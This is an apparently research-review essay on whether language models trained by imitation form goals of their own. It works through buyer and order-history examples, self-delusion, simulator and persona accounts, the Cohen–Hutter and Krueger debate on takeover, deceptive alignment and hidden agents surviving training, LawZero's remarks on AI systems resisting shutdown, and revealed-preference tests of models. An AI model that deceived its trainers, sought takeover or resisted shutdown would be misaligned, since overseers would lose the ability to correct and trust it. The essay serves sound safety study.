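If the software draws orders at random in proportion to their probabilities, the first order has a 31% chance of being expensive. If it is, the probability of the budget-spending goal rises from 0.30 to 0.77, and the chance that the next order is also expensive rises from 0.31 to 0.64. One draw isn't decisive, since a cheap order next would lower the goal's probability to 0.43. But as orders accumulate, that probability tends towards either 0 or 1 and stays there.

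If the screens remain alike, drawing orders one by one gives exactly the same distribution as picking a buyer at random on the first day and imitating only that buyer from then on. About 30% of such runs settle on spending the budget, rising to about 77% among those that open with an expensive order. The goal in each run arises by chance, without anyone selecting it, and the record of past orders keeps it in place.

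The software around the model also affects this. If it always takes the model's most likely order and starts with an empty history, it places cheap orders indefinitely. If a member of staff first enters one expensive order by hand, the same software places expensive orders indefinitely. If the software hides all earlier orders from the model, no goal persists from one order to the next.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested how a history of earlier actions affects language model agents managing a simulated stock portfolio. The agents had instructions to maximise profit but received messages during the simulation urging them to favour low emissions. The newer models, all from 2025, kept to profit almost perfectly over 30 steps. The researchers then gave them a history in which an older model, GPT-4o-mini, had already drifted towards low emissions. Qwen3-235B and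 the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the instructed goal.

In another test, the history consisted of the model's own actions. Each agent pursued profit for 15 steps, then the researchers changed its instructions to ask for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. The version of Sonnet that reasons before acting switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models. Nearly every run followed one goal completely rather than mixing the two, as we would expect from the formula after a long history. The results show that a history can outweigh an instruction in some models, but we can't tell whether inference about goals was the reason, because all the models had been through post-training and were given explicit instructions.

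Mistakes can persist in a similar way. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that a model's past errors in its context lead to more errors, an effect it calls self-conditioning. Asking the model to check its own work did not remove the effect, but limiting the context to the most recent turns improved performance considerably. The mixture formula may explain this, since a worker who has just made several errors is more likely to be careless, so an accurate imitator would predict more errors. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), summarising experiments by Sinha and colleagues, adds that self-conditioning occurred regardless of model size and disappeared when the models used a thinking mode. Scale alone therefore doesn't seem to stop a model from treating its own output as a sample of somebody's work.

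### When a model mistakes its own action for evidence

A goal can persist in this way without any mistake by the model. When the model samples an expensive order, there is usually no hidden buyer whose real wishes it could get wrong. A separate problem arises when the demonstrators acted on facts that are not available to the model.

Suppose the buyers phone their suppliers each Monday, and the log leaves out the calls. Supplier A is on strike one week in ten, and the buyers order from supplier B in those weeks and no others. An imitator trained on the log learns to choose B 10% of the time. Once it has chosen B, it predicts what would follow during a strike, because every order from B in the log was placed during one. It will predict further orders from B, and if it also writes the buyers' emails, it may warn the factory about a strike. But it chose B at random, with no information about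 supplier A, so the probability of a strike is still 10%.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this a self-delusion and trace it to a confusion between observing an action and carrying one out. Let θ stand for the hidden fact, a for the action and o for what the model observes afterwards. The two ways of updating are:

after watching an expert: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

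after acting oneself: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and do(a) marks an action the model itself chose. The second line leaves out P(a | θ), the probability that an expert who knew the hidden fact would act this way. A model that updates correctly learns from the results of its action but not from having taken it.

They illustrated the difference with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which machine is best plays it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The researchers calculated how an imitator that doesn't know this would play over twenty rounds, and did three runs for each way of updating. When the imitator treated its own plays as if an expert had made them, only one of the three runs found the best machine. Another played machine 3 in 19 of the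 20 rounds although it paid out only five times, and the third settled mainly on machine 2. With the correct rule, all three runs were playing the best machine almost every time by the end.

Losses did not correct the first method because it treated playing machine 3 as stronger evidence for that machine than a loss was against it. Each play multiplied the odds that machine 3 was the best, compared with any other single machine, by 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. A failure to pay out multiplied those odds by 0.25 / 0.75, or one third. A losing play therefore doubled the odds. The system's persistence came entirely from this faulty inference, though an observer might well conclude that it wanted to play machine 3.

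The same mistake can occur in text. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author in writing usually know who it is, so the guess in the context now looks like it came from someone informed, and the model may build on it.

More demonstrations won't solve the problem. To learn the correct rule from experience, the model needs to find out what an expert would do after the model's own choice. If the model picks B in a week when the buyer picked A, the rest of that week's record no longer applies. A record in which a buyer did pick B doesn't help either, because it comes from a week with a strike. Ortega and colleagues propose having an expert follow the model's actions and say at each step what they would have done. They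 also note that the error becomes negligible when the model can observe enough about the situation. For example, if the screen reported the strike, the model would have nothing left to infer from the order.

Training on the model's own attempts can also reduce the error. Douglas and colleagues trained a small model on records of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten of the code's settings were the same in every game. The other five changed each time, and only the experts knew them. The model learned to predict success once it had set the last switches, whether or not they were right. After further training on its own attempts, labelled with whether the lock had opened, a measure of this false confidence fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate hardly changed, from 16% to 17%, because it still had no access to the five changing settings.

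### Whose goals are they?

If a predictor can act as a cost-cutter in one session and a budget spender in the next, it seems odd to attribute either goal to the predictor. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that current language models sometimes infer, approximately, the beliefs, desires and intentions of the text's likely author, and that these inferences influence what the models write next.

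Andreas's simplest demonstration uses an encyclopedia written by three types of author. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe all of them, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each, with the three types equally common, and trained a small language model on them without labelling the authors. When he sampled new articles from the model, 31% fitted type A, 33% fitted type B, and the rest fitted only type O. The collection as a whole was incoherent, but individual articles kept to one author's views, much as a long run of orders comes to reflect one buyer's goal.

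By the fifth statement of an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the model's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the model from the average internal state for type A articles, it wrote type A articles 89% of the time. The right internal state can make the model act like an agent with communicative intentions, but Andreas does not think the model as a whole is one, because it cannot keep a consistent view of its toy world across samples.

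These toy authors differ in what they believe. Andreas's evidence that models represent goals is weaker. He cites experiments in which Lin and colleagues asked questions whose most common answers on the internet are false. Answers were truthful about 38% of the time with a standard prompt, 58% when the prompt introduced a Professor Smith who wanted to answer truthfully, and less than 20% when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories. Andreas takes this as evidence that models represent an author's desire to inform. But professors and conspiracy theorists also write differently, so the models might have responded to the prompt's style without representing anyone's aims.

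A related account, which spread through online forums on AI alignment in 2022, calls the trained model a simulator and the characters in its output simulacra. It compares the simulator to the laws of physics, which govern the movement of a chess player's hand but don't have the player's wish to win. Similarly, a model can write both sides of a quarrel, and a character's goal can end with the scene. According to Douglas and colleagues' summary, Shanahan and colleagues (2023) add that a model simulates a weighted combination of all the characters that fit the text so far, rather than one definite character. In the purchasing example, the weights are the values of P(g | h).

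The comparison with physics leaves open how a network computes what a character will do next, and whether the character has goals or only appears to have them. *Heads or Tails* (2025) treats a simulacrum as a likeness that appears to an observer, and distinguishes simulating a system from implementing it. This distinction matters less once the software can act. For example, a model simulating a buyer with a budget will spend real money if it has access to the ordering system.

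### What the distinction predicts

Researchers can test whether goals belong to the model itself or only to the characters it writes. Suppose one model writes both sides of a negotiation between a buyer and a supplier. If the goals belong only to the characters, each side should press for its own advantage, and the deals should resemble those that such people reach in the training data. If the model itself favoured low prices, its suppliers would concede too easily, and the same bias should appear in other settings where prices matter, whichever character the model was writing.

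A bias of this kind would not be enough to establish a goal, because the ideal predictor also favours cheap orders at first, giving them a probability of 0.69 because most buyers are thrifty. Evidence should override this preference, and in the example one or two expensive orders are enough. A preference that remained after fifty such orders would be hard to explain as a starting probability. The test is less conclusive for real models, since they give later evidence less weight than the formula does.

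An ideal predictor should also reproduce a character's incompetence. The conspiracy prompt fits this, since it lowered the truthfulness of models that could answer more of the same questions correctly under another prompt. And there should be no sign of a goal of making accurate predictions. A model with that goal might steer a conversation towards text that is easy to predict, but imitation training gives it no practice at this. (Whether a real imitator might still form an objective beyond those of its demonstrators is a matter of dispute.)

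The account also predicts that a simulated character may pursue a goal badly. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times in a row. Three diamonds always win. Starting with hearts wins half the time, whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. They suppose that a model learns from players who choose at random. Among those players' winning games, a third start with diamonds and two thirds with hearts, because few players who start with diamonds choose it twice more. If someone asks this model for a winning game, it starts with diamonds only a third of the time. After diamonds, it would always choose diamonds twice more, since no other continuation wins, but its first choice reflects how the players in the data would have continued.

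A capable agent that wanted to win would always open with diamonds, because it could count on its own later moves, and it would win every game. The imitator wins two thirds of its games, compared with three in eight for the random players. So even a perfect predictor can be a mediocre agent when someone gives it a goal.

If developers retrain the model on its own winning games, the share of games that open with diamonds rises from a third to a half, then two thirds, then four fifths, and approaches 1 with further rounds. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this procedure leads to an optimal policy in any game of finite length with finitely many states and actions, as long as the original model gives every action some probability. In a small experiment with noughts and crosses, a model prompted to win scored 0.71 against a random opponent when it moved first, and 0.83 after two rounds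 of retraining. The model is still learning to predict games in every round, but developers have selected those games by their outcome, so after enough rounds its play reflects the selection criterion more than the habits of the original players.

### One character for a long time

The predictor is easiest to distinguish from the character when the character changes often, and harder to distinguish when a model acts as one character for months. Suppose the history contains 16 expensive orders and 4 cheap ones, which is typical of a budget spender. The odds in favour of the budget-spending goal are then about 290 billion to one. It would take 18 cheap orders in a row to bring the odds back to roughly even, and the model would almost never produce such a run by itself. Its orders are therefore practically identical to those of an agent with the goal.

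The model still differs from a human buyer in how it can lose the goal. If someone deletes the order history, the probability of the budget-spending goal immediately drops back to 0.30, whereas a human buyer who loses the order book still wants to use up the budget. On the simulator view, a goal should disappear with the text that supports it, and the firm can test this by starting a new session.

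People who build agents often remove this difference. They may let the agent keep notes that it reads at the start of every session, or give it the same instructions each time, which restores the character after any reset. Post-training can also make one character likely before the model has read any history. The persona selection model of Marks, Lindsey and Olah, as *R²A* (2026) summarises it, holds that later training and context together shape which of the available characters a model expresses. In such a system, the goal still belongs to the character in a sense, but that gives the firm little reassurance, because it will meet the same character in every session.

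Even a strongly favoured character can give way to another, though. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports the probabilities an assistant model assigned to text it had earlier written in another role, with and without the instructions for that role. Without them, the model gave the opening words a much lower probability, but the gap shrank over the next several dozen tokens (words or pieces of words). The paper suggests, speculatively, that the model was shifting from the assistant towards the other character as evidence accumulated.

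### Histories that the training data does not cover

The ideal predictor does what its demonstrators would probably have done, given the history. This determines its behaviour for histories like those in the log, but not what a real trained model will do after a distribution shift.

Suppose that no screen in the log listed more than ten earlier orders. One model learns to weigh every order on the screen, and another learns to weigh only the last ten. Both match the ideal on every screen in the log, so they have the same loss. The firm then uses both models with a longer list. Each places forty orders typical of a budget spender, and then the finance department replaces the next ten with cheap ones. For the first model, the forty earlier orders are still overwhelming evidence for the budget-spending goal, so it gives a probability of 0.20 that the next order is cheap. The second weighs only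 the ten cheap orders and gives a probability of 0.90. Once the finance department stops intervening, only the first model goes back to spending.

The first model uses all the evidence, but it is the ideal predictor only if buyers never change their goals. If real buyers sometimes became thrifty after a reprimand, ten cheap orders in a row could be a sign of such a change, and an ideal predictor would take that into account. A log with only ten orders per screen may contain too few such changes to estimate how common they are.

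For some histories, the right prediction is unclear. A model might place thousands of orders an hour or continue for years without a break, which no human buyer has ever done. Before asking what a buyer would do next, we'd have to decide which features of a human buyer to keep. The training data doesn't determine that choice, so the trained model's behaviour will depend on whatever general pattern it learned.

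## The argument over whether an imitator forms objectives of its own

Researchers disagree about whether a model trained by imitation could form an objective of its own. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave imitation learning as a way to build an agent that isn't goal-directed, in the forum essay just before *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2019) in a series. A commenter replied that if the demonstrator pursues goals, the imitator has to predict what that person would do in situations the training data doesn't cover. The commenter saw no way to do this without the same sort of computations as a goal-directed agent, and thought an imitator that couldn't generalise would be more like a tool than an agent.

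Shah accepted that an imitation of people would be goal-directed to the extent that people are. But he thought a goal taken from someone else was different in kind. If he switched from one goal to another and his AI assistant switched with him, the assistant had been aiming at whatever Shah wanted all along. It would also lack some of the usual instrumental goals (aims, such as gaining money or avoiding shutdown, that help with almost any other goal).

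Another commenter asked what would make the assistant switch goals, since a network that finished training while Shah pursued one goal would probably go on pursuing it. Shah agreed, but said he meant a system that keeps learning from the person. Suppose a new manager tells a firm's buyers in a meeting to favour local suppliers. If the firm retrains its purchasing model on each week's orders, the model will soon favour them too. A model that finished training last year will keep choosing the old suppliers even though the buyers no longer favour them, because the information it receives has not changed.

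The claim that an imitator must compute as its demonstrator does assumes that nothing else would produce the same behaviour, but a model can often handle a slightly unusual screen by averaging the orders on similar screens. Averaging won't help much if the warehouse burns down, so the claim becomes more plausible as situations become less familiar. Even then, a more capable imitator should only copy the person's existing level of skill more accurately, whereas a more capable person would be better at getting what they want.

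### How an approximate copy could lose human limits

David Krueger's short post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) argues that the copy might plan in ways the person would not. The argument has three steps:

1. Human decisions come from a process that involves planning. A flexible model that favours simple explanations should learn a good approximation of this process.
2. The model probably won't learn exactly the right process.
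3. The model might therefore carry out a planning process that is not aligned with human aims. Such a process seems likely to have instrumental goals and to be dangerous.

Krueger gives the example of a person who plans only a limited number of steps ahead, or whose utility has an upper limit. A model imitating this person might learn their planning without the limit.

Suppose the buyers compare costs only over the next four weeks. No contract in the log lasts longer than that, so a planner that counted all future costs would have made the same choices. A supplier then offers a two-year contract that costs $10,000 to join and saves $500 a week. The buyers would count $2,000 in savings and decline, while the planner that counts all future costs would count $52,000 over 104 weeks and sign.

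Signing might even please the firm. But a longer horizon also makes instrumental goals more worthwhile. Gaining control of another department's budget might take months and bring benefits for years, so a planner that looks only four weeks ahead would not attempt it.

Krueger lists three doubts about the argument. First, the person may have information that the model lacks, in which case the model's solution may differ greatly from the person's. For example, the buyers' phone calls to suppliers aren't recorded, so the model might learn how often buyers choose each supplier instead of how they plan. Second, mistakes in the copy may be fairly harmless. A model that plans five weeks ahead instead of four would rarely cause trouble. Third, developers could choose a type of model that can't easily represent planning, though such a model might also predict people less well in new situations.

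Some experimental evidence suggests that safety limits can be harder to copy than the task itself. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compares models that imitate a safe teacher with models that imitate one that ignores safety. The experiments cover a simple mathematical control problem, a simulated quadcopter that must reach a given location, and a language model that carries out customer-management tasks. In the quadcopter experiments, the safe teacher avoids regions marked as high-risk or handles the risk of disturbances.

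In all three settings, the models learned to imitate both teachers about equally easily on the training tasks, but generalising to new tasks was considerably harder with the safe teacher. This supports Krueger's concern that a model can match a cautious demonstrator in training without learning caution that carries over to new tasks. It doesn't show that the models had goals of their own, because a model might only have learned which actions were safe on the tasks it had seen.

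### Whether perfect planning is the simpler explanation

Krueger's critics argue that human data would rule out the dangerous kinds of planning. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*, 2025), Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced imitator would very likely not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept everyone's death if they did. An advanced imitator should imitate people well, and an AI that took control and then let humanity die out would be imitating them extremely poorly.

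They also answer six arguments for the opposite view. In the Attention Director Argument, part of the predictor seizes resources to predict better. In the Cartesian Demon Argument, the predictor takes seriously the idea that intelligent beings are broadcasting its data. In the Character Destiny Argument, the predictor continues a story about an AI takeover. The other three concern simplicity, planning and deception, and bear more directly on how an imitator might acquire its own objectives.

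In their version of Krueger's argument, "achieve X as well as possible" is often simpler than "achieve X as a human would", so an imitator might model some human actions as perfect planning, and then plan perfectly itself in similar situations. For most goals, the best possible plan would involve taking control of the world's resources first. Krueger described the concern similarly in an online discussion, saying that superhuman planning was presumably simpler than human planning.

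Cohen and Hutter reply that no human has ever planned perfectly in this sense. Chip manufacturers work extremely hard to make smaller chips, but their work clearly differs from a plan to take over the world to ensure success. A predictor also has to explain its whole dataset, and the hypothesis that people act normally in most situations but plan perfectly in a few would be needlessly complicated.

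A calculation shows when this reply works. Suppose that the buyers' four-week limit takes ten extra bits to describe, and that each extra bit halves an explanation's initial probability. The explanation without the limit starts ahead by 1,024 to one. Now suppose the log shows the buyers turning down attractive two-year contracts, and that each refusal has a probability of 0.9 if they plan four weeks ahead and 0.1 if they plan without limit. Each refusal multiplies the odds in favour of the limit by nine, so after four refusals the explanation with the limit is ahead by about six to one.

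If the log contains no long contracts, the odds stay at 1,024 to one against the limit. So the dispute depends partly on how often the training data includes decisions that a human limit affected. Cohen and Hutter have a good case on world domination, because nearly everything people do is evidence against a planner that would seize power first. The data may contain much less evidence about a smaller change, such as a somewhat longer horizon.

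Cohen and Hutter also consider whether a learner might settle on an explanation that is close to the right one but wrong. They answer that training rewards a model for explaining the data well, not for resembling a better model. If a small change would improve the predictions, an advanced learning algorithm will probably make it. But in the two-year contract example, the change would not improve predictions on the log, so training would not favour it.

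Krueger called a similar objection a very good argument, but suggested that neural networks may not learn like ideal Bayesian predictors. A network might first learn planning as a general explanation of human behaviour, and only later learn people's limits and habits. In between, it might plan without those limits. This danger seems small if training continues long enough and the data shows the limits, since a half-trained predictor normally controls nothing. The danger would be greater if developers stopped training early and deployed the model.

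### A planner inside the predictor

Cohen and Hutter trace another argument to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A model that can simulate people who reason about means and ends must be able to do such reasoning itself. The part of the model that does this reasoning might then compute that the best way to achieve its ends is to gain control over humans, and do so.

Cohen and Hutter first reply that predicting people requires human reasoning, which is fairly good but a bit lazy, and not the kind that would use every available resource to make sure of success. They also reply that such a subroutine, or part of a program, needs a goal, a list of available actions and a model of what those actions do, and returns a plan. For example, it might return a sequence of keystrokes that would send emails and access a bank account to get computers manufactured, but computing that sequence doesn't send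 any emails.

The subroutine could cause real effects directly if its available actions were to write particular values into the computer's memory. Its plan would then take effect as soon as it returned an answer. But imitating human reasoning gives the model no reason to pose the problem this way. The model has to predict what a buyer would do with a buyer's options, which don't include writing to the computer's memory.

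This answers the claim that an ability to plan automatically produces an agent that acts for itself, but the plans can still have effects. When the firm connects the model to its ordering system, the system can act on the model's plan, which then serves the buyer's goal. Cohen and Hutter's reply gives no reason to expect otherwise.

In a separate online discussion, alignment researchers distinguished between a model that plans because it is imitating people who plan and a model that plans how to imitate them accurately. The first would have something like the demonstrators' goals, while the second would have accurate prediction as a goal and would act like a person only because this helped it predict. One participant observed that it was much easier to get the language models of the time to plan by having them imitate human planning than by setting up a case where accurate prediction required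 solving a hard problem. This suggests that those models were mainly of the first kind, but the observation was informal, and a model could do some of both.

Another participant expected this to change in more capable models. A complete description of a human brain would be very long, so a predictor that favours short descriptions might prefer a capable reasoner that works out how people behave from wider knowledge, such as their evolutionary history. The participant thought such reasoning would require goals as well as beliefs, but couldn't say how capable a model would have to be for this to happen.

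### Whether a hidden agent could survive training

In what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, a model whose goal differs from its training objective behaves well during training so that training won't change its goal, then pursues that goal after deployment. Cohen and Hutter point out that the examples in "Risks from Learned Optimization" concern reinforcement learning, so they construct a version for imitation. An agent inside the predictor predicts people accurately until training ends, then tries to take control of humanity.

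They object that this agent needs very specific beliefs. It has to believe that it is part of a program on a machine on Earth, that its outputs during training affect how the program changes, and that its later outputs will affect the outside world. An agent would emerge inside the predictor only because it helped with prediction, and to do that it doesn't need to consider anything that happens after the current prediction or identify itself with any particular object in the world.

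This objection is more convincing for the purchasing model than for a language model. The purchasing log contains no descriptions of how firms train AI systems, but the internet contains many. A language model has to predict those descriptions, so its training favours learning the facts in them. Cohen and Hutter could still say that learning how people train language models differs from using that information to guide one's own actions. Experiments are needed to determine whether training on text also leads a model to use the information in this way.

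Cohen and Hutter's other objection is that training would gradually damage the hidden agent. The deceptive model must contain a part that works out what a human would do, and the agent's only useful job during training is to pass on this answer. A fixed instruction to pass it on would predict just as well. The agent's parameters would improve the model more if they did something else, such as identifying exceptions to the usual human behaviour.

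The agent might share its parameters with the part that predicts humans. Cohen and Hutter compare this case to a network that learns to identify the subjects of images and the artists of audio recordings, then trains only on images. Its ability to recognise artists will fade as training adjusts the shared parameters for images. They expect the same to happen to an agent that is no longer needed for training.

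The argument's proponents concede that it isn't conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. Another complication is that ordinary gradient training changes a parameter only if a small change to it would affect the loss. If the agent's decision to pass on the answer were so firm that small changes to some of its parameters made no difference, training might leave those parameters unchanged.

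Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. A parameter that keeps 99.99% of its value at each step, with nothing else changing it, has less than 0.01% of its original value left after 100,000 steps. So the objection is stronger for training that includes weight decay, or some other pressure towards simplicity, than for gradient steps alone. Cohen and Hutter did not test the objection on a trained network.

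### What a safe imitator could still do

Cohen and Hutter's argument allows for an imitator with goals inherited from the people it imitates. A model that spends the December budget because the buyers did would be a good imitation, and so would a model that plans its orders as a worried buyer would but feels no fear. Neither threatens human survival, so the argument is consistent with both. Cohen and Hutter also accept that a predictor may need to simulate human means-end reasoning.

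The main responses to Cohen and Hutter's paper appeared on a forum where Vasco Grilo (2024) posted a draft of it. One commenter agreed with the conclusion but thought the argument was weak, because people may have failed to take over the world for lack of ability, even if some would have liked to. If so, we can learn little from history about what an accurate imitator would do with far more power than any human has had. The commenter expected imitators to be safe because they would probably not become that powerful.

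A defender of the paper replied that most people have little interest in extreme power, and that someone who received $10 million would gain little by taking large risks to turn it into $10 trillion. The critic doubted that this holds for everyone, and said it would be surprising if fewer than 10% of people wanted $10 trillion without the broad consent of others, assuming they could get and spend it. The point about ability weakens the premise that nobody has ever taken control, but leaves the other premise, that very few people would accept extinction, mostly intact.

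Another commenter objected that some people want extinction or mass death, and that a model could imitate them. The defender answered that such people are unlikely to train the most powerful models, and that leading models imitate most people. This answer is incomplete because, on the mixture-of-goals account, a prompt that points to an unusual person can outweigh the average values of the people in the data.

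A system might exceed human limits even if it imitates each human action accurately. A firm could run thousands of copies of its purchasing model at once, each behaving like an ordinary buyer, and together they could buy a supplier's entire stock in minutes. The result would depend on both how the firm used the copies and how accurately each one imitated a buyer.

The conclusion also depends on imitation remaining the whole of the training. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which they consider much more dangerous. Developers often combine the two methods by rewarding an agent while penalising it for departing from the probabilities of a model trained only to predict. The penalty is usually a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

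KL = Σ P_agent(action) × log [ P_agent(action) / P_predictor(action) ]

If an agent always takes an action to which the predictor assigns a probability of 1%, its divergence is about 4.6. If the probability is one in a trillion, the divergence is about 27.6. The penalty therefore discourages an action only to the extent that the predictor assigns it a low probability. In a situation that no buyer has faced, a predictor that avoids extreme probabilities may assign 1% to something no buyer would actually do, and an agent could then do it with only a small penalty.

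In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025), Cohen, Hutter and colleagues describe all the leading language models of the time as agents trained for reward and penalized for departing from a purely predictive model. They argue that if that model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted policy, the penalty no longer reliably controls an advanced agent. Hutter and Cohen's confidence in pure imitators therefore doesn't extend to these reward-trained agents.

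### LawZero's account of implicit agency

LawZero, a research nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is more worried about imitation. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* uses the term "implicit agency" for goal-directed behaviour that the designers did not explicitly specify. Agency is explicit when, for example, engineers run a model in a loop with instructions to keep acting until a task is done. Implicit agency covers both inherited goals and goals that arise in later training, so the purchasing model's December spending could count if it served a goal.

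According to LawZero, a model trained by imitation learns what it means to be goal-directed and absorbs both good and bad objectives to some degree, because some of the people whose writing it learns to predict are expressing goals. LawZero suggests, for example, that AI systems have resisted shutdown because humans generally don't want to die. It argues that reinforcement learning in post-training then makes the model act more like a coherent agent.

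The mixture-of-goals account already makes the first part of this plausible. LawZero's evidence is less direct because it comes mainly from incidents and experiments with deployed or near-deployed models, all of which had also been through post-training. LawZero acknowledges that such studies don't necessarily show where the behaviour came from. A model might resist shutdown because it imitates human self-preservation, because shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task, or because post-training rewarded persistence. To show that imitation was the source, researchers would need to find the same tendency in base models, or change the goals expressed in the training text and see whether the tendency changed.

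LawZero largely agrees with Cohen and Hutter that imitation can reproduce human goal-directedness, but they differ on how much this matters. Cohen and Hutter ask whether such an imitator would cause extinction, and find human-like goals reassuring. LawZero is also concerned with lesser harms and with how later training may affect goals learned by imitation.

Bengio and colleagues propose an alternative called Scientist AI. Its core learns to estimate whether a statement about the world is true. LawZero argues that there is no reason for the core to become goal-seeking, because its objective is never to reproduce human writing. This is a claim about the design, and LawZero leaves whether it holds in practice to later work.

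Suppose a buyer writes in December that the factory urgently needs 200 units. An imitator learns that buyers write such emails in December, and can write one itself. A truth estimator estimates how likely it is that the factory really needs 200 units, and it should discount the email somewhat because buyers with money left in the budget tend to exaggerate. So it still has to represent what buyers want, but it uses this information to judge their claims and is not trained to make such claims itself.

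Training a system to estimate what is true, instead of to imitate humans, would remove an obvious route to inherited goals. It would not by itself answer the arguments about hidden agents, since an agent could in principle emerge inside a truth estimator as well as an imitator. Cohen and Hutter's objections about the agent's beliefs and about training damage would apply to both systems, but their main argument, that an accurate imitator behaves like a human, would apply only to the imitator.

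The firm could also turn a truth estimator into a purchasing agent. For each possible order, the software could query the estimator for the probability that the order would prevent a shortage at an acceptable cost, and then place the order with the highest probability. The combined system would pursue a goal, but the firm's engineers would have written that goal into the query, where they could read and change it.

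## Tests of choice: do language models act as if they had stable preferences?

Economists can test whether a series of choices could come from one fixed set of preferences, even if they don't know what those preferences are. Since 2023, researchers have applied this test and several related ones to language models. Many models pass, and some score higher than people do. These results are weaker evidence that the models have goals if systems without goals can also pass.

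### Afriat's theorem

Suppose a buyer stocks two kinds of part, A and B, and spends exactly $10 on them each week. Prices change between the first week and the second.

| Week | Price of A | Price of B | Parts bought | Cost | Cost of the other week's parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 of A, 4 of B | $10 | $8 |
| 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 of A, 2 of B | $10 | $8 |

In week 1, the buyer could have had the week 2 parts for $8 and spent the remaining $2 on more parts. If more parts are always better, the buyer must strictly prefer the week 1 bundle. But by the same reasoning, the week 2 purchase implies the opposite, and no utility function can rank each bundle above the other. The buyer also wasted money, because making the two purchases in the opposite order would have got the firm the same six parts of each kind for $16 instead of $20.

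Economists call this a revealed-preference cycle. *Revealed Rationality* by Andrews (2026) gives the general rule. A purchase reveals a preference for the chosen bundle over every other bundle that cost no more at that week's prices. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids any chain of such preferences that leads back to its starting point, if at least one bundle in the chain was strictly cheaper than the one chosen over it. By Afriat's theorem (1967), a finite set of purchases obeys GARP exactly when some continuous, concave utility function that rises with the quantity of goods explains all of them. The test needs the requirement that utility rises with quantity, because otherwise a function that values every bundle equally would explain any purchases.

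The week 1 and week 2 purchases form the shortest possible cycle. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) classes this as a violation of a weaker axiom that compares only pairs of purchases. With three or more goods, a longer cycle can occur even when no pair violates that axiom.

Passing the test doesn't show which utility function the buyer has, so even a consistent record can leave the next choice hard to predict. Suppose the buyer had taken 6 of A and 2 of B in week 1, then 2 of A and 6 of B in week 2. Each bundle would have cost $14 in the other week, so there is no cycle. If both parts cost $1 in week 3, the buyer could take 9 and 1, 5 and 5, or 1 and 9, and the record would still pass.

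A buyer can also easily pass the test by luck when the record is short. If the buyer spent the $10 at random each week, a cycle would appear only if each week's purchase was also affordable at the other week's prices. This is true of a third of each week's options, so the chance of a cycle is 1/3 × 1/3, and a random buyer passes eight times in nine. The test is much harder to pass with a longer record. In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) applied it to an experiment in which 154 people each made 50 choices among three goods, and only 20 of them passed.

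Since most people fail a long test, economists usually report how badly a record fails. The critical cost efficiency index counts an alternative as affordable only if it cost at most a fraction e of what the buyer spent. The score is the largest e that leaves no cycle. In the table above, each alternative cost $8 out of $10, so the score is 0.8. A score of 1 normally means the record has no cycles. Aguiar and Kashaev cite evidence that the index depends heavily on how researchers design the choices, so comparisons are safest between subjects who did the same task.

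### Language models with a budget

In an early test, reported in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model that then powered ChatGPT, divide 100 points between two goods in each of 25 rounds, at varying exchange rates. The task had four versions, each with a different pair of goods: two risky assets, money today and money in a month, money for the chooser and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. They ran each version 100 times and conducted a parallel experiment with 347 people from a representative US sample.

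| Version | GPT runs with no cycle, out of 100 | GPT's average score | People's average score | GPT, prices stated the other way round | GPT, choosing from 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 95 | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 89 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Sharing | 81 | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 92 | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

Luck doesn't explain the high scores, because 99.9% of simulated subjects who chose at random produced a cycle. But the scores depended on how the choices were presented. The original prompts gave prices as the number of units one point bought. When the researchers instead gave the number of points one unit cost, GPT's scores fell in all four versions, even though the budgets stayed the same. They also fell when GPT had to pick from 11 listed divisions. People's scores dropped too in some versions, but by less.

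Chen and colleagues also estimated utility functions from the answers. People's differed between versions. In the version with a stranger, for example, they put a weight of 0.735 on their own money and 0.265 on the stranger's. GPT's hardly differed. The weight was between 0.50 and 0.52 in every version, and the parameter for how readily it swapped one good for the other was between 0.46 and 0.52.

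Dividing the points in proportion to the exchange rates in the prompt would produce almost exactly these numbers. If a point buys two units of A or one of B, this simple rule puts two thirds of the points into A. These choices maximise a utility function with both parameters at 0.5, so they pass Afriat's test on any set of budgets, even though the rule doesn't depend on what the goods are. The experiment doesn't establish that GPT-3.5 followed this rule, but it is suspicious that the model appeared to have the same preferences when choosing tomatoes as when choosing a stranger's income.

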